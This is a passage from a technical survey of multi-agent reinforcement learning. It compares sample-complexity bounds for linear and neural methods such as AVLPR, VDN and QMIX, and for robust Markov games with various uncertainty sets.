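
The original AVLPR needs a fixed upper bound on what each player could still gain by deviating at a state. If the players explore with their own policies instead of uniformly, their estimates are occasionally very large, and nobody knows how to prove such a bound. The new version allows the bound to be random, as long as its average is small. The players run the learning procedure several times and, at each state, keep the run with the smallest total bound. The total bound from a single run exceeds twice its average with probability at most 1/2, so the chance that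 this happens in all of ten independent runs is less than one in a thousand. All players must keep the same run, because each player's bound depends on how the others behaved in that run. The bonuses also vary between actions, so that a large possible error for a rare action doesn't inflate the bonuses for the others.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation*, get a smaller bound by assuming that the learner can return to any state it has visited before, as players of many video games can by loading a saved position. Each player keeps a small core set of states and actions whose features represent everything seen so far. If the players come across a state that their core sets don't represent well, they add to the sets and start learning again. The bound is

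d² · H^6 · m² · log(S) / ε² transitions

if S isn't too large. For Go, log(S) is only about 400, but a continuous state space has infinitely many states. In that case the bound is d^3 · H^6 · m² · A_max / ε².

The table gives the bounds for ten players with ten actions each, H = 10 and ε = 1, without constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Bound | 100 features | 1,000 features | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
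| PReFI | m^4 · H^10 · d^4 / ε^4 | 10^22 | 10^26 | episodes |
| AVLPR | d^4 · H^6 · m² · A_max^5 / ε² | 10^21 | 10^25 | episodes |
| Refined AVLPR | m^4 · d^5 · H^6 / ε² | 10^20 | 10^25 | episodes |
| Core sets, with return to visited states | d² · H^6 · m² · log(S) / ε² | 10^12 | 10^14 | transitions |

The first three would be impractical to run if the algorithms really needed this many episodes. A table with 100 states corresponds to 1,000 features. For that game, PReBO needs 10^11 episodes and Nash-VI needs 10^18. The linear methods are useful when there are few features and very many states. With 100 features, the refined bound is smaller than PReBO's only if the game has more than about three million states.

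The bounds may be far from the best possible. Even for learners with a full simulator, the only lower bound Fan and colleagues give is of order d · H^4 / ε² transitions, or 10^6 for 100 features.

Imitation learning can avoid part of the difficulty. The learner sees no rewards and tries to recover an equilibrium by watching experts play it. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) requires the linear formula to hold only when the other players follow the experts' policy. Each player then faces just one π_-i, so the argument about essentially tabular games doesn't apply.

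As with other fixed data, the records have to cover deviations by a single player. Here coverage depends on the features, so a state missing from the records can still be covered if its features resemble those of recorded states. If the learner can query the experts for their actions in any state it reaches, the bound no longer contains a coverage coefficient.

### Beyond linear features

Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm for more general formulas. Each player keeps a probability for every policy in some class, evaluates each policy against the other players' current policies, and shifts probability towards the better ones. The number of episodes needed grows as 1/ε^4 and polynomially in a measure of how complex each player's own values are. The players don't need to exchange messages or share a random seed during training. The method covers some games with continuous states and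 actions, such as control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards.

The result is a CCE only against deviations within the chosen class. Even if the class contains all Markov policies, a deviation that uses memory can gain a lot, as in the earlier two-step example. Wang and colleagues construct games in which such a deviation gains at least H/4, a quarter of the largest possible total reward.

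### What neural networks represent

In deep multi-agent learning, a neural network learns its own features. None of the guarantees above cover that case, but the same choice between joint and individual values comes up.

Independent learners each train a network for their own actions. Player i's network has A_i outputs, so all the networks together have A_1 + ... + A_m. This requires no particular structure in the game, but each player's learning problem changes as the other players learn.

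Other methods add a critic, a network that estimates values during training, while each player still acts on its own policy. In a method that Ryan Lowe and colleagues proposed in 2017, the critic takes all the players' actions as inputs. With ten players and ten actions each, 100 inputs are enough to describe a joint action, so the network can be small. But it must predict values for 10^10 joint actions, most of which never appear in training. This works if joint actions that the network represents similarly also have similar values. Some later methods use a critic that takes the state but not the actions as input, which is closer to V-learning's table V.

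Factored value functions are designed for teams that share one reward. Value decomposition networks (VDN), which Peter Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, assume that the team's action value is a sum:

Q_team(s, a) = Q_1(s, a_1) + ... + Q_m(s, a_m)

QMIX, by Tabish Rashid and colleagues (2018), replaces the sum with a small network f whose output never falls when one of the Q_i rises:

Q_team(s, a) = f(s, Q_1(s, a_1), ..., Q_m(s, a_m))

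In both cases the team finds its best joint action by letting every player pick its own best action. With ten players and ten actions each, the team compares 100 numbers instead of 10^10.

| Method | What it represents | Growth with the number of players | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | values of own actions | sum of the action counts | none about the game, but the target moves |
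| Critic that sees all actions | value of each joint action | inputs grow with the sum, joint actions with the product | the network generalizes to untried joint actions |
| VDN | a sum of individual values | sum of the action counts | shared reward, no interaction between the players' actions |
| QMIX | an increasing function of individual values | sum of the action counts, plus the mixing network | shared reward, the ranking of a player's actions doesn't depend on the others |

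Rashid and colleagues illustrate the difference between VDN and QMIX with a small game. One player first chooses between a safe option, in which the team always gets 7, and a game with these team rewards:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 1 | 8 |

If the team has tried all four joint actions equally often, the best-fitting sum gives (2, 2) the average of row 2 plus the average of column 2, minus the overall average, which is 4.5 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 6.5. VDN therefore chooses the safe 7. QMIX can represent the table exactly, because action 2 is better whatever the other player does, and it finds the 8.

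QMIX cannot represent the junction, however. Suppose the two drivers form a team that receives the sum of their rewards. Going raises the total from 1 to 1.5 if the other driver stops, but lowers it from 1.5 to 0 if the other driver goes. Which action is better depends on what the other driver does, so no increasing function of individual values fits all four totals. A sum of individual values, fitted to equal amounts of data from each joint action, makes both drivers stop, for a total of 1 when 1.5 is possible. Either method may still find a good joint action if most of its data come from that action and similar ones, since it then doesn't need to fit the rest.

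Learning can take many samples even when the network is compact. In the earlier team game with one hidden joint action, a player never lowers the reward by playing its part of that action, so QMIX can represent the rewards exactly. For 20 players with two actions each, the individual networks have only 40 outputs in total, but the team still needs about 500,000 trials on average to find the reward.

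### What the experiments test

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from older experiments on StarCraft II battles, in which each unit is a player and the whole army shares a reward for beating the game's built-in opponent. In 2018, Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX did better than VDN and independent Q-learning. Two years later, Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent learners could match or beat QMIX and other joint methods on several maps if they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much a policy changes in each update.

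Cui and colleagues call such results surprising because an individual value function doesn't reflect changes in the other players' policies. The small updates may partly explain the results, since each player's target moves slowly if every player changes slowly. Some of the independent learners with guarantees also work this way.

These results are weak evidence about large games in general. Benjamin Ellis and colleagues showed in 2022 that, on many of the standard maps, a policy whose only input is the number of the current time step can win a substantial share of battles, so players on those maps may not need to react to much.

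The 2026 experiments address other questions. On coordination tasks, Gonzales and colleagues found that players trained with their smoothed equilibrium did about as well as those trained with Nash-based methods when paired with their training partners, and were considerably more robust with unfamiliar partners. Viano and colleagues' deep imitation method clearly beat behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, in Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4. Only one player moves at a time in these games, so there is no product of action counts to avoid.

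None of these experiments varies the number of joint actions on its own and measures how many samples each method needs. In StarCraft, a battle between three marines on each side has 9^3 = 729 joint actions, while one with 27 marines against 30 has up to 36^27, or about 10^42. But in the larger battle the learning team also faces more enemies, is outnumbered and needs different tactics, so a difference in training time could have many causes.

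A cleaner test would give each player several copies of every action. At the junction, ten copies each of going and stopping would raise the number of joint actions from 4 to 400 without otherwise changing the game. One could then count the episodes until no player can gain more than ε by deviating. StarCraft win rates can't replace this count, since an army may win most of its battles even when one of its units could improve the result by acting differently.

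## Games with uncertain transition probabilities

So far, the players have learned from the same game they want to do well in. In practice, they often train in a simulator whose transition probabilities differ slightly from the real ones, and a small difference can matter a lot. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game between a fisherman and law enforcement. The state of the game is the number of times the fisherman has been punished for illegal fishing, and he loses his licence at 100. The environment depends on a parameter p. A Nash equilibrium learned with p = 0.051 leads to no punishments, while one learned with p = 0.049 ends with the loss of the licence.

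In a robust Markov game, each player judges a joint policy by its worst case over a set of possible transition probabilities. A player's feedback is then no longer unbiased, as V-learning and Q-FTRL require. Feedback is unbiased if one observed outcome equals, on average, the payoff of the player's action against the others' current policies.

### Planning for the worst case

The learner has a simulator for the nominal transition probabilities P(s' | s, a, h). Player i considers every distribution q possible that is within a distance ρ_i of them:

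(1/2) · Σ_s' |q(s') − P(s' | s, a, h)| ≤ ρ_i

This is the total variation distance, and ρ_i is the player's radius. There is a separate set for every step, state and joint action. The player's Q-value uses the lowest expected value of the next state over this set:

Q_i^π(s, a, h) = r_i(s, a, h) + min over q of Σ_s' q(s') · V_i^π(s', h+1)

A robust CCE is a joint policy from which no player can raise its worst-case value by deviating before it sees its recommendation.

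In effect, an adversary can move up to ρ_i of the probability from the best next states to the worst state, even if the nominal game never goes there. Suppose the drivers at the junction flip fair coins, so that at step 2 an open junction is worth 0.5 and a jammed one is worth 0. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary can make the junction jam with probability 0.1 even without a collision. Going at step 1 while the other driver stops is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 instead of 1.5.

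Each player has its own worst case, so a two-player zero-sum game is generally no longer zero-sum once the players plan for uncertainty.

### Why one next state is not enough

In an ordinary game, a player can compute r + V(s') from a single next state s'. This number is noisy, but its average is correct because the expected value is linear in the transition probabilities. For the same reason, the player doesn't need to know what the others did and can treat their random actions as part of the environment.

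Wang gives a small example in which this fails. There are two possible next states, worth 0 and 1, and ρ = 1/2. Player i always takes the same action. The other players choose between two joint actions with equal probability. The first always leads to the state worth 0, and the second always leads to the state worth 1.

| Transition | Nominal probability of the good state | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
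| After the others' first joint action | 0 | 0 |
| After the others' second joint action | 1 | 1/2 |
| Average of the two | 1/2 | 0 |

The player's payoff is 1/4, the average of the first two worst cases. But a player who records only how often each state follows its own action sees the averaged transition, whose worst case is 0.

No other formula based on a single next state works for all transitions. To be correct when the next state is certain, it must return 0 for the bad state and 1/2 for the good one. If a joint action leads to each state with probability 1/2, the formula returns 1/4 on average, but the true worst case is 0. Playing more rounds reduces the noise but doesn't correct the average.

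### Estimating every joint action

Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the transitions of each joint action separately. Their algorithm, DR-NVI, samples every cell equally often, like the joint-action method for ordinary games, but solves the estimated game with worst-case Q-values. For estimated probabilities p, the worst case is

max over α of [ Σ_s' p(s') · min{V(s'), α} − ρ · (α − min V) ]

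where α is a cap on the values, between the lowest and the highest value of V. This is easy to compute, but the best cap depends on p, which makes the worst case nonlinear.

DR-NVI finds a robust Nash equilibrium, CE or CCE with

S · H^3 · D · A_1 · ... · A_m / ε² transitions

where D is the smaller of H and 1/ρ_min, and ρ_min is the smallest of the players' radii. D limits how much the values of two states can differ. Each step adds at most 1 to the difference, and planning for the worst case shrinks the difference from later steps by a factor of 1 − ρ. The total is at most 1 + (1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)² + ..., which is never more than 1/ρ. For H = 10, D is 10 if every radius is 0.1 and 2 if every radius is 0.5.

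If D = H, this is the same bound as for ordinary games with a simulator, and larger radii make it smaller. So planning for uncertainty doesn't increase the bound for a joint-action method. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order S · H^3 · D · A_max / ε² for learners that fix their sampling in advance. Because this lower bound depends on A_max rather than the product of action counts, it leaves open whether the product is necessary.

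### Changing the uncertainty set

In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024) gave the first method that avoids the product without requiring very small radii. They first average the nominal transitions over the other players' actions, then draw the set around this average. In the example above, this makes the payoff 0 by definition. They argue that this is closer to how people behave in economic experiments, where people tend to consider the risk of the average outcome instead of averaging the risks of each joint action. At the same radius, their set makes a player at least as cautious as the standard set does.

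A player now needs to know only the averaged transition for each of its own actions. But the worst case is still nonlinear, so their version of Q-FTRL draws about H² · D / ε² samples for each own action in every round. It runs about H^3/ε² rounds, and the total is

S · H^6 · D · (A_1 + ... + A_m) / ε^4 transitions

The result is a different kind of CCE, which averages the players' worst-case values over a list of product policies. This average is no longer the same as the worst-case value of the mixture so, as Shi, Gai and colleagues note, their bound isn't directly comparable with earlier ones.

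Jiao and Li (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, keep a separate set for each joint action but change its shape. In their contamination sets, the next state follows the nominal probabilities with probability 1 − ρ and an arbitrary distribution otherwise. The worst case is then

(1 − ρ) · Σ_s' P(s' | s, a, h) · V(s') + ρ · min V

This is linear in P, so (1 − ρ) · V(s') + ρ · min V is an unbiased estimate from one next state. In the example, the worst cases are 0 and 1/2 for the two joint actions and 1/4 for the averaged transition, so it no longer matters which average comes first. Q-FTRL needs few other changes, and finds a robust CCE with

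S · H^3 · D · (A_1 + ... + A_m) / ε² transitions

where D is the smaller of H and 1/ρ. Jiao and Li also prove a matching lower bound, except that it has A_max in place of the sum. For two-player zero-sum games, their method finds a robust Nash equilibrium. This is possible because each player loses the same share of every transition to its own worst state. At each step, the two players' payoffs therefore still add up to a constant, whatever they do.

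Contamination sets are less conservative than the standard ones. The adversary must take the same share of probability from every next state, including the bad ones, whereas the standard adversary takes it all from the best states. The two sets are identical when the nominal transitions are deterministic, as they are at the junction, so the difficulty with the standard sets arises only when they are random.

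Another option is to keep the uncertainty sets very small. Jiao and Li report that a robust version of V-learning from 2023 avoids the product of action counts if ρ is at most ε/(S · H²), or 0.0001 for H = 10, S = 100 and ε = 1. But total variation sets this small lower a player's value by at most ρ · H at each step, or ρ · H² = ε/S in total, so an ordinary CCE would be almost as robust.

### A batch of next states per round

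Wang avoids the product of action counts even with the standard sets, with one change to the shared-sample method for ordinary games described earlier. In each round, the learner calls the simulator n times for the players' joint action instead of once. Each player then uses its own values and radius to compute the worst case for the observed next-state frequencies, and passes the resulting loss to its bandit algorithm.

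The batch reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, the joint action leads to the good or the bad state with probability 1/2 each, so the true worst case is 0. If 55 of 100 next states are good, the player computes a worst case of 0.05. If 45 are good, it computes 0 rather than −0.05, so the errors don't cancel. On average, the estimate is too high by 1/4 for n = 1 and by about 1/√(8π · n) for large n, which is 0.02 for n = 100.

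In general, the bias is at most the range of the values divided by 2√n. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, because the worst case depends only on the probability that the next state's value exceeds each possible level. The bound also holds for every joint action, including those that the players never try, so the learner doesn't have to estimate them all.

The factor of 1/ε^4 comes from multiplying the number of rounds by the size of the batch. The error at each step may be only about ε/H, so that the errors add up to ε. Since values differ by at most D, the bandits need about A_max · D² · H² / ε² rounds. The bias doesn't shrink with more rounds, so the batch has to be large enough to make it small in every single round, which takes n = D² · H² / ε². With S states and H steps, the total is

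S · A_max · H^5 · D^4 / ε^4 transitions

If ρ = 0 for everyone, there is no bias and n = 1 is enough, which gives the earlier bound for ordinary games.

Dividing this bound by DR-NVI's shows that Wang's is smaller if

A_1 · ... · A_m / A_max > H² · D^3 / ε²

With ten actions per player, H = 10 and ε = 1, this requires at least seven players if ρ = 0.1 and at least four if ρ = 0.5. Lowering ε to 0.1 with ρ = 0.1 raises the minimum to nine. The next table compares the methods for ten players with ten actions each, H = 10 and S = 100, again without constants and logarithms. Π is the product of the action counts and Σ is their sum.

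| Method | Uncertainty set | Transitions | ρ = 0.1, ε = 1 | ρ = 0.5, ε = 1 | ρ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-NVI | standard | S · H^3 · D · Π / ε² | 10^16 | 2 · 10^15 | 10^18 |
| Shared batches | standard | S · A_max · H^5 · D^4 / ε^4 | 10^12 | 1.6 · 10^9 | 10^16 |
| Q-FTRL with averaged transitions | around the average over the other players | S · H^6 · D · Σ / ε^4 | 10^11 | 2 · 10^10 | 10^15 |
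| Q-FTRL with contamination | contamination | S · H^3 · D · Σ / ε² | 10^8 | 2 · 10^7 | 10^10 |

Only the first two rows concern the same problem. The constants are also large. For ρ = 0.1, ε = 1 and a failure probability of 5%, Wang's full guarantee requires about 3 · 10^15 transitions. At the first step, that means about 700 million rounds at every state, each with a batch of 15,000 next states. The full guarantee for the ordinary game of the same size requires about 5,000 times fewer transitions.

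The extra factor of 1/ε² may not be necessary. The example shows that the bias of this estimate shrinks only as 1/√n, so a better bound would need a different estimate or a different analysis. Some single-agent methods eliminate the bias by using a random batch size. The first of these needed an infinite number of samples on average, but a later version made that average finite.

### Linear features and online play

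In May 2026, Gai and Shi extended robust learning to large state spaces and to settings without a full simulator. In both cases, they center the uncertainty sets on the transition probabilities averaged over the other players, so their results don't cover the standard model.

Each player has d features that depend on the state and the player's own action, as in the independent linear models of the previous section. With a simulator, the learner samples at most d(d + 1)/2 well-chosen combinations of state and own action for each player and estimates the rest by regression. The bound is H^9 · d^3 / ε^4 transitions, regardless of the number of states. For H = 10, d = 100 and ε = 1, the bound is 10^15 transitions.

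In online play, the worst case may send the players to a state that the nominal game never reaches, so they can't learn its value by playing that game. Miao Lu and colleagues proved in 2024 that even a single robust learner can't generally achieve sublinear regret from such play. One workaround is to assume that the lowest worst-case value is always zero, so the learner knows the worst outcome's value in advance. The online bounds that Gai and Shi list for the standard sets still grow with the number of joint actions or its square root.

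Gai and Shi instead let the players train in altered versions of the game. The learner supplies an estimate of the values, and the environment uses the transitions that are worst for that estimate. To learn at step h, the players go through the first h − 1 steps in this worst-case environment and take step h in the nominal one. This resembles training robots or self-driving cars on deliberately difficult scenarios, but it requires an environment that the learner can manipulate.

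Their regret after T rounds is of order H² · d · A_max · √T, but this counts only one policy per round. In each round, the algorithm runs T iterations for each of the H steps, and each iteration collects about T trajectories for each of the m players, so all T rounds together use about m · H · T^3 trajectories. Finding an ε-approximate robust CCE takes about H^4 · d² · A_max² / ε² rounds, so the number of trajectories grows as 1/ε^6. For ten players with ten actions each, H = 10, 100 features and ε = 1, the formulas give 10^10 rounds and 10^32 trajectories. The bound is polynomial in the number of players, but far too large to be practical.
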